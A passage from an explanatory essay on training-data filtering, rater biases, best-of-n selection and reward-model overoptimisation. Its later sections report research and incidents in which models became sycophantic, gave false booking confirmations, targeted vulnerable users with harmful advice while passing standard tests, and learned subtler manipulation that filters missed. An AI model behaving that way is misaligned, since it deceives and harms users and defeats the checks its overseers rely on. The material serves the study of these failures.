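*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *w*/*c*].

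Filtering helps only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong text than of the correct text. Suppose 95% of the text is correct. A filter that keeps 10% of the correct text and 5% of the wrong text raises that share to 97.4%. A very strict filter that keeps 1% of the correct text and 2% of the wrong text lowers it to 90.5%. A quality score unrelated to accuracy gives no improvement on average. The replica of GPT-3's classifier seems to have produced such a score, since it rated reliable and unreliable news sources about equally.

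Another exception is the start of a document, where a model trained on many shuffled pages has no evidence yet of whether the page is shuffled. When the researchers measured loss on only the first token, the model trained with shuffled text lost its advantage, and they don't expect larger models to avoid this. The exception matters little in practice, because people rarely use a model to predict the first word of a random web page.

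Limited computing power is the most important case where filtering still helps. The unfiltered pool began as the worst of the datasets and became the best only with large models and long training.

### Could this work for all of Common Crawl?

The full pool contains 240 trillion tokens, and unfiltered text needs much more computing power to overtake filtered text when the pool is larger. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on RefinedWeb after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three passes over the 2-billion-token pool and ten passes over the 10-billion-token pool. So a pool 15 times as large required about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, but a model with 80 million parameters never caught up on the 10-billion-token pool.

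Mohri and colleagues used these crossing points to estimate what the whole archive would require. The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each model size, they estimated the largest pool at which unfiltered text could still catch up with RefinedWeb. One set of estimates assumed that developers train on 600 tokens per parameter, and the other assumed that they make four passes over the pool. They then fitted a power law relating pool size to computing power and extended it to 240 trillion tokens. Under both assumptions, unfiltered text would need about 10³⁰ operations to catch up at that size.

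The estimate is around 2,000 times higher than the largest current training runs, which the paper puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and ten times higher than a forecast the paper cites for 2030. On these figures, developers who train on the whole web should keep filtering for now.

The estimate is very uncertain. The whole archive is 24,000 times larger than the biggest pool in the experiments. Training a billion-parameter model for ten passes over that pool takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, and the estimate is for a run more than a billion times larger. If the true exponent of the power law differed from the fitted one by 0.2, the estimate would change by a factor of about 7.5.

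The fit has an R² above 0.99, but it uses at most five points, one for each model size. The researchers read those points off smoothed curves, and they predicted some of the crossings behind the curves from runs that had not yet crossed.

The agreement between the two versions doesn't add much confidence either, because both use the same experiments. The two versions also describe very different models. At 10³⁰ operations, 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters that goes through Common Crawl about 42 times, while four passes imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

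Larger samples of the web also contain a higher proportion of duplicated pages. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a version of DCLM-Baseline built from a modest part of Common Crawl and 83% of one built from 20 times as many files. The full pool therefore contains much less distinct text than its token count suggests. The same is true of the filtered sets, so it's hard to say whether duplication favors them or the full pool.

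A larger study of filtering supports the general idea that the best dataset changes with scale. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, built QualityPajama, a collection of 23 datasets made from Common Crawl by filtering, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite pages. They trained more than 2,000 models and described the loss on each dataset as

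*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

Changing the data altered every part of this formula, so the curves for different datasets often crossed. Suppose the middle term is 1/*D*^0.2 for one dataset and 1.2/*D*^0.25 for another, with *D* in billions of tokens. If everything else is equal, the first dataset is better up to about 38 billion tokens, and the second after that. A developer who compared them at 10 billion tokens would choose the wrong one for a large model. The best dataset also depended on whether parameters, tokens or total computing power was in short supply.

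Each model in this study saw each page only once, so repetition can't explain the crossings. The mix of text alone can change which dataset works best as models grow. The study did reproduce one earlier finding, that keeping only pages with a high PageRank works no better than leaving out that filter.

Ardalani and colleagues also show that these curves can be unreliable. They fitted the formula to 299 combinations of training and test data, with about 40 results for each. In 59% of cases the fitted value of *E* was close to zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict nearly every word with certainty. The problem was worse when the training and test text differed more. More stable fitting methods gave the same broad trends, so the crossings are probably real, but precise predictions far outside the data are less trustworthy. Mohri and colleagues fitted a different curve,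 over a similarly limited range of model sizes.

### Better predictions may not mean better answers

Mohri and colleagues measured loss on three collections: C4, a cleaned set of English web pages; FineWeb-Edu, the educational pages described earlier; and Cosmopedia, text written by a language model. All three are closer to what filters select than to raw web text, so the tests should have favoured the filtered pools. This makes the unfiltered pool's better result more impressive. For the same reason, the tests did not measure any benefit for other languages or for many of the informal kinds of writing that filters remove.

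The best loss in the main comparison was 3.37. That is about as uncertain as choosing among 29 equally likely tokens, so even the best model was weak. The researchers also tested three sets of simple questions and found roughly the same trends, but with much more noise. As we saw earlier, a filter can improve exam results while making a model worse at predicting the filter's reference set. So a crossing in the loss curves doesn't guarantee one at the same point for the abilities developers care about.

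The study also covers only pretraining. Developers then train their models on instructions and preferences, which could make filtering more or less important. If a large model stores good and bad text separately, later training may only need to teach it which to use. Mohri and colleagues cite a study in which toxic text in pretraining made toxic behaviour easier to remove afterwards. But later training might not affect everything the model learned from bad pages, and a user's unusual question could bring out what remains.

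Developers can also reorder the data instead of discarding any, for instance by saving the best text for the end of pretraining. In one test by Fang and colleagues, this made almost no difference. Models given DCLM-Baseline during the last tenth of training scored 41.0, and models given the same share mixed in throughout scored 41.3.

Finally, the pool dates from before 2023, when the web contained little text written by language models. Mohri and colleagues expect the share of such text to grow and don't know whether it will do harm. It could be a difficult case for their explanation, because a model has very little to help it tell a fluent page containing a false claim from an accurate one.

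## What do raters approve of besides quality?

If a kitchen scale reads a few grams high or low at random, the average of several readings will be about right. But if it adds 50 grams whenever the bowl is blue, averaging won't remove the error, and anyone who keeps only the bowls with the highest readings will end up with too many blue ones.

Developers who select training data by approval use raters to measure quality. Raters' careless mistakes are mostly random, so extra votes reduce their effect. Extra votes don't remove the influence of length, confident tone, flattery and familiar wording, because many raters respond to these in the same direction. Nearly all the evidence on these influences comes from the ratings themselves, so it doesn't establish whether a model trained on the ratings picks up the same tastes.

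### Length and formatting

Raters tend to prefer longer answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowdworkers' scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. But longer answers are often better, so this alone doesn't show that the raters were wrong.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate length from quality. They had a language model answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers took part in judging the answers. When comparing two answers, the lawyers picked the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker ones to be longer than the better ones and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the best answers' original advantage over chance.

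Suppose the best answers originally won 70% of their comparisons, 20 points above chance. Length would account for about 13 of those points and everything else for about 7. If the same answers were shorter than the ones they were compared with, they would win about 44%.

A good legal answer covers exceptions, which takes words, so Yang and colleagues don't conclude that the lawyers were biased. Their estimate also assumes that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Still, a filter based on such preferences would probably discard many short answers that were just as good as the long ones it kept.

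The evidence on formatting is thinner. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, warns that emojis and a conversational style may win votes for answers that are no more informative. It doesn't measure the size of the effect.

### Confidence and doubt

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave five chat models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, then had crowdworkers mark the errors. They also carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

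| Tone | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most, even though the crowdworkers' instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so their percentages are rough, and the cautious answers may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance.

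Deleting every answer that the crowdworkers marked as wrong would remove cautious answers about three times as often as assertive ones, even though the cautious answers were about half as likely to contain an error.

Overall scores have a similar weakness. A separate group rated each answer from 1 to 5, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Good answers may simply sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores. In an earlier experiment from the same paper, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less.

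Suppose a user asks which planet is the hottest. One answer is "Probably Venus, because its thick atmosphere traps heat, but I'm not certain." Another is "Mercury. It is the closest planet to the Sun, and its surface reaches 430 °C by day." The correct answer is Venus, although the facts given about Mercury are true. A rater who doesn't know the answer and can't look it up has little to go on except style, and the second answer sounds more expert.

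Judging by style can be reasonable. Suppose every question has one confident answer and one hesitant answer, and that 80% of the confident answers and 60% of the hesitant ones are right. If the errors are independent, a rater who always picks the confident answer chooses correctly in 73% of the cases where exactly one is right. Keeping only the rater's choices raises the accuracy of the data from 70% to 80%, but it also removes every hesitant answer, including correct ones like the one about Venus.

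With the researchers' error rates from the table, the same habit would lower accuracy from 81% to 75%. About 75% of the assertive answers and 87.5% of the cautious ones had no factual error, so the rater would choose correctly in only about 30% of the cases where exactly one answer is right. Confidence is a useful clue when writers sound confident because they know the answer, but it is much less useful when a model can adopt the same tone on request.

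### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices when the others stayed the same.

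Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that most increased an answer's chance of being preferred, but truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

In a second experiment, crowdworkers chose between two replies to a user who held one of 266 misconceptions. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers also didn't hold the misconceptions, so their choices reflect how persuasive the replies were more than any wish to be flattered.

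The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a flattering reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering reply scored higher 45% of the time. A filter based on these scores would therefore discard many short, truthful corrections.

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade both how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They compared HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the part of users, with Chatbot Arena, which contains votes from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries.

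The gap in the last two columns is how often the preferred answer agreed more, minus how often it agreed less.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

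When two answers differed in how much they agreed with the user, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In HH-RLHF, agreement helped an answer more when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user made an invalid moral claim, which is what a developer would want. In Chatbot Arena, agreement helped most when the user made an invalid moral claim, so selecting data by those votes would tend to remove disagreement where users most need it.

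The Community Alignment raters sometimes rewarded candour. They slightly preferred less agreeable answers to invalid moral claims, and the preference was stronger, with a gap of −7.7, when users made unsupported claims about themselves. The three datasets used different people, instructions and questions, and any of these could explain why raters' preferences differed.

The grader's labels differed from human labels about 8% of the time, so gaps of two or three points are uncertain, but two other graders gave the same overall direction. It may also be hard to correct for flattery by asking raters to watch for bias. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased.

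### Familiar wording

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters also prefer familiar-sounding text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They base this on older psychological findings that people like what they have encountered before and tend to believe what is easy to read.

To test the idea, they used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The researchers measured typicality by how probable each answer was, per token, according to a language model that had only been through pretraining. They described approval as

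approval = true usefulness + α × log-probability + noise,

where α measures the pull of familiar text. They estimated α at 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another, give or take 0.07.

In the standard preference model they use, an answer that scores *d* points higher than its rival wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). If we take the estimate of 0.57 at face value on this scale, an answer whose tokens are typically twice as probable as its rival's would win about 60% of the time, even if both were equally useful.

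This is good evidence that raters favour predictable text among answers they consider equally correct. But those answers may still differ in usefulness, and conventional wording is often clearer, so part of α may reflect real quality.

The preference is more worrying when a request has many good answers. If ten jokes about coffee are equally funny, a filter based on approval will tend to keep the ones that most resemble jokes people already know. That reduces the data's coverage without improving its quality. Further training doesn't make every model less varied, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models trained on example answers can also turn out more varied than the data they are meant to match.

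### Models as raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use language models instead. Some of these models favour length even more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of model raters in several languages, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while two smaller models favoured them about 2 points less. When people called a comparison a tie and the model didn't, the model picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the models' rankings.

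As with the lawyers, some of the preference for length may reflect completeness. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model raters scored answers against a list of points that a good answer should cover. Longer answers to the same question scored higher. But of the two models that wrote the answers, one used about 230 characters and scored 0.875 on average, while the other used about 520 and scored 0.868, so the shorter answers apparently covered just as many points. A comparison of two models isn't conclusive, but a clear list of requirements may stop a model rater from rewarding length for its own sake.

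A list of values can also introduce a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched thousands of values for ones likely to make a model rater favour sycophantic answers. The 20 they selected included empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, which a developer could easily ask for with good intentions. The search was designed to find bad cases, so it doesn't show how common they are.

The order of the answers also affects ratings. PRIMEAPE's model raters favoured whichever answer came first. People are affected too, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a difference of only 5.1% among its human raters and cites figures of 25% to 75% for early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. A developer can deal with this bias fairly easily by asking twice with the order swapped, but that doesn't help with length or tone, which are part of the answer itself.

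In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for other errors. They had three models score 300,000 training examples from 0 to 5. One example asked which part of Donald Trump's body a bullet hit in 2024, and the answer said that nobody had shot him. A GPT model gave the example a 5, while a person gave it a 1 because the bullet had hit Trump's ear. Presumably the model had no more information about the event than the answer's author did.

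Pang and colleagues estimated the errors from the scores alone, since checking 300,000 scores by hand would have defeated the purpose. They assumed that an example and its two nearest neighbours in meaning deserve the same score, so any disagreement among their scores must come from errors. If there were only two possible scores and a rater gave the wrong one 10% of the time, two neighbours would receive different scores 18% of the time. A developer who observed the 18% could then infer the 10%.

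The full method uses groups of three to estimate how often an example that deserves a given score receives each other score. By this estimate, most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were off by only one point, while Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B made more errors and were less consistent.

The method has trouble with small but important differences. Changing "Venus" to "Mercury" barely changes a sentence's meaning as a computer measures it, but can make a right answer wrong. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that averaging over many examples limits the effect of such errors.

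The method also assumes that the chance of an error doesn't depend on anything else about the example, and the biases discussed here break that assumption. If a model overrates a whole group of similar, confident answers, they all receive the same inflated score and the method finds no disagreement. It can therefore detect random scoring errors, but it may miss errors that consistently favor one kind of answer.

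### What approval still measures

Approval is also quite informative about quality, especially when the raters are experts. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians picked the answer they preferred from each pair of medical answers and scored both for accuracy and harmlessness. The paper concludes that preference is a poor guide to safety, partly because the preferred answer was no more harmless than the other in 46% of comparisons.

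Most of that 46% were ties. The preferred answer was more harmful in only 4% of comparisons and less accurate in 2.1%. So when a clinician gave the two answers different scores, the preferred answer was less harmful about 93% of the time and more accurate about 97% of the time.

These figures probably make the clinicians look somewhat better than they are, because the same person gave both the preference and the scores, and someone who likes an answer may also rate its accuracy generously. Hosking and colleagues saw the reverse with crowdworkers, who gave an answer lower scores for factual accuracy when it responded to the wrong question, although this didn't affect whether its statements were true.

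Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the clinicians' choices. Accuracy and harmlessness scores alone gave a fit of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while length, clarity and completeness gave 0.59. Clarity and completeness do make a medical answer better, though they class all three as surface features. All the features together, including whether the answer refused or told the user to seek help, gave only 0.73, so the two groups overlap a great deal.

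When ties are common, though, other features decide many of the choices. The model that clinicians liked most received a failing score for harmlessness 18% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up. (The models didn't all answer the same questions, so this isn't a fair contest between them.)

Raters' stated reasons also suggest that they care about correctness. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), about half of the raters' short explanations contained a word from a list associated with correctness. The list includes "complete", "informative" and "missing" as well as "accurate" and "false", so fewer than half of the explanations may have been about truth.

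A simple preference can work better than a detailed checklist. In JudgmentBench, lawyers put pairs of answers in the intended order 66.9% of the time when they compared them directly, and 54.2% of the time when they scored each answer separately against expert-written criteria. Pooling judgements from several lawyers widened the difference. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for checklists. Some of the advantage came from length, as we saw, and other checklists might have done better. But direct comparisons took less than half as long, and they may let experts use qualities that are easier to recognise than to list.

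Approval is more trustworthy when faults are easy to see. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers scored 0.94 for agreement on whether an answer refused a request but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, where 1 is perfect agreement. Being able to look up a fact doesn't help raters much if it takes several minutes and the answer already sounds right.

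## What happens to a model trained on what raters approved?

Raters' preferences affect a model's answers when a developer uses their choices to train the model or to pick among its answers. Best-of-n selection is the mildest method because it doesn't change the model. It keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers, either to show a user or to use as training data. Reinforcement learning changes the model in many small steps that make high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can also train each new model on the approved answers of the previous one.

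### Keeping one answer in n

With *n* = 16, best-of-n keeps one answer in 16, or about 6%. If scores are normally distributed, the kept answer scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the model's mean, about as far above it as the top 10% of pages in our earlier example. Because best-of-n keeps an answer to every question, it doesn't remove whole subjects as a page filter can, but it can still remove particular ways of answering.

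To measure how far selection has changed the model's output, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of

probability after selection / probability before selection.

A value of 0 means that selection changed nothing. For best-of-n, using natural logarithms, the divergence is

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

We can derive this by ranking the model's possible answers by score. If a share *u* of answers score below a particular answer, that answer wins when one of the *n* draws produces it and the other *n* − 1 all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1). With *n* = 16, the best answer becomes 16 times as likely, and an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this multiplier over the selected answers gives the formula.

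The divergence is about 1.84 for *n* = 16, 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 10 for *n* = 60,000. These values assume that no two answers tie. If the model often repeats itself, the true divergence is smaller. The formula doesn't include the reward model, so the divergence measures how strongly a developer has selected, but not whether they have selected for the right thing.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

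*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) measured how stronger selection affects the answers. Because human judgements would have cost too much, the researchers replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as correct by definition. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Then they selected answers using a smaller model's score and checked the gold scores of those answers.

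The small model's score kept rising as selection got stronger, while the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

*d* × (α − β × *d*)

for best-of-n, and

*d* × (α − β × log *d*)

for reinforcement learning. The unselected model scores 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. α describes how fast answers improve at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off.

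If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n works best at *d* = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers, and the gold score there is 1.25. The score declines with more answers, but would return to 0 only at about 200 billion. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood stronger selection. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter model writing the answers gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

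Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for a similar gain. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal reward-model scores, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton link the two parts of their formulas to different Goodhart variants. Regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score partly selects for noise, explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the small model's score from the start. They think extremal Goodhart causes most of the gold score's later fall, because strong selection produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. They didn't expect adversarial Goodhart, since their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that the formulas may not hold for models that are.

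The experiment measures how badly a reward model predicts approval, so a perfect copy of the gold judge would have shown no decline. The paper's main stated limitation is that it does not measure how badly approval tracks quality. Even a reward model that perfectly copied human raters would share their tendency to approve confident mistakes.

### How large should n be?

More recent work focuses on where the decline begins and how to avoid it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines reward hacking as a case where, beyond some setting, true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising.

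A reward model can do very well in ordinary tests and still become more likely to pick a bad answer as it chooses among more candidates. Suppose it ranks answers perfectly, except that one answer in every thousand is bad and gets its top score. About 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the model agrees with the raters on at least 99.8% of pairs. If it picks its top-scoring answer from 16 random ones, there is a 1.6% chance that the answer is bad. With 1,000 answers, the chance is 63%.

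*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when *n* is large, and proposes a more cautious method whose performance doesn't fall as *n* grows. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge best-of-n by its win rate, which is how often raters would prefer the selected answer to an ordinary one. By that measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* does as well as any method could if the reward model usually agrees with the raters about pairs of ordinary answers.

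The developer still has to choose *n* well, so Sriraman and Block also offer a variant that penalises making any answer much more likely than it was before selection. The variant's win rate provably doesn't decline as *n* grows.

The right amount of selection also depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-judge experiment in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest gain a developer could reach grew roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log *M*) only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

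For the smallest reward model, log *M* fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Either way, extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns.

Their theory explains this by the limits of the comparisons, which can only identify good answers among those they include. The best of *N* normally distributed values lies about √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above the average. The theory suggests letting the KL divergence grow in line with log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, this means that a developer with twice as many comparisons can choose from about twice as many answers. The theory also implies that if a reward model made ideal use of its comparisons, selecting too hard would stop helping but would never lower expected quality. The decline in real experiments therefore comes from how imperfectly the reward model learns from its comparisons.

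Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model changes, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of answers it now has to judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β × *d* × log *k* if α and β stayed the same. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds in simulation. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from one round to the next, although some ways of starting each round failed to recover from early mistakes. New comparisons can make a reward model match the raters' preferences more closely, but they can't correct flaws in those preferences.

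### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had that problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the default model at the time, that made the model much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

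By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), OpenAI published a first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The explanation said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

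In its longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

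A modest change in how two training signals are weighted can reverse what a model learns, even if the signals themselves stay the same. In an invented example, a frank answer gets 3 points from the primary signal and 1 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 2 and 4. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 2.8 to 2.2. The flattering answer wins once that weight falls below 75%, and at 60% it leads by 2.8 to 2.2.

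Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

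The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it measured the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. If a model learns to win approval by flattery, such a test will tend to count the flattery as an improvement. The expert testers' comments were more useful because they didn't depend on what users liked.

The episode doesn't show how much of the damage the thumbs-up signal caused by itself. The update also included newer data and changes to memory, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good.

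### Training on users' ratings alone

A few months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model trains on user ratings with few checks on those ratings. They started with a small, safety-trained chat model. In each of several rounds, other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the chat model then learned from the best- and worst-rated conversations.

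The conversations covered emotional support, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. The researchers designed them so that some harmful answers would earn approval. In the booking conversations, for example, users couldn't see that a booking had failed, so they rated a false confirmation higher than an honest error message. Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all of them, but within a few rounds it had learned to deceive users or encourage bad decisions.

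In another version of the emotional-support test, only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while still treating almost everyone else appropriately. This can earn a model the highest average rating, because each group gets the answers it rewards. The model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's, presumably because the tests didn't include the cues that triggered the behaviour.

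Williams and colleagues then tried to remove the bad examples from the training data. A second language model removed conversations it classified as harmful, whatever rating the user had given. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In some cases, obvious misconduct became rare, but the model learned subtler forms of manipulation that the second model was less likely to detect.

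A filter can leave behind the harmful conversations that are hardest to detect. Suppose users approve 1,000 conversations, of which 80 are obviously harmful and 20 are subtly harmful. If the second model filters out 95% of the obvious cases and 20% of the subtle ones, 4 obvious and 16 subtle cases remain. The harmful share has fallen from 10% to about 2%, but most of the remaining cases are the subtle kind that the filter usually misses. Further training on users' approval can then make subtle harm more common.

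Adding examples from existing safety datasets worked less well. The model's scores on the standard tests improved, but harmful behaviour remained common in the emotional-support conversations, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

These results show that this can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens with real people. The researchers chose situations in which approval and users' interests conflict, and they acknowledge that one set-up was unrealistic. They found the same tendency in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. Early tests of a simpler method, which trains on successful conversations, gave similar results, so the problem doesn't seem to depend on a particular training method.

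### A habit that spread to later models

A preference can outlast the training that introduced it if a developer reuses the model's answers as training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that involved a reward for style, not ratings from users. After the release of GPT-5.1 in late 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". During training, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written with and without the Nerdy instructions.

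Some of the model's answers then went into the examples used to train later models. GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than its predecessor. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training examples containing creature words. It had also found an unusual number of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, however, so filtering out every example that mentioned them would have discarded ordinary text.

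### Why repeated selection reduces variety

People can create a similar loop without intending to train anything. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from images users have already selected.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this leads. In their model of the process, a person sees *K* outputs and picks one, and each output's chance of being picked is

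its appeal / total appeal of all *K* outputs.

The next model trains only on the outputs that people picked. If we assume that it learns their distribution perfectly, average appeal rises in each round by at least

[(*K* − 1)/*K*] × variance of appeal / highest possible appeal.

The paper writes appeal as e^*r*, where *r* is the reward. Average appeal rises whenever outputs differ in appeal, but it can't exceed the highest possible value. The differences must therefore shrink toward zero, and average appeal must approach its maximum. Selection adds no new kinds of output, so only the most appealing outputs the first model could produce remain. If several kinds tie for the highest appeal, they all survive in their original proportions.

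To see how this works, suppose a model gives confident, plain and hesitant answers, with appeals of 3, 2 and 1. These are fairly mild preferences: in a direct choice, a confident answer beats a plain one 60% of the time and a hesitant one 75% of the time. If people choose from a very large number of answers, each kind's new share is

old share × appeal / average appeal.

The first model's average appeal is 1.5, so the share of confident answers doubles in the first round, from 10% to 20%.

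| Round | Confident | Plain | Hesitant | Average appeal | Variance of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 1.80 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 44% | 22% | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 47% | 42% | 11% | 2.37 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 70% | 28% | 2% | 2.69 | 0.25 |
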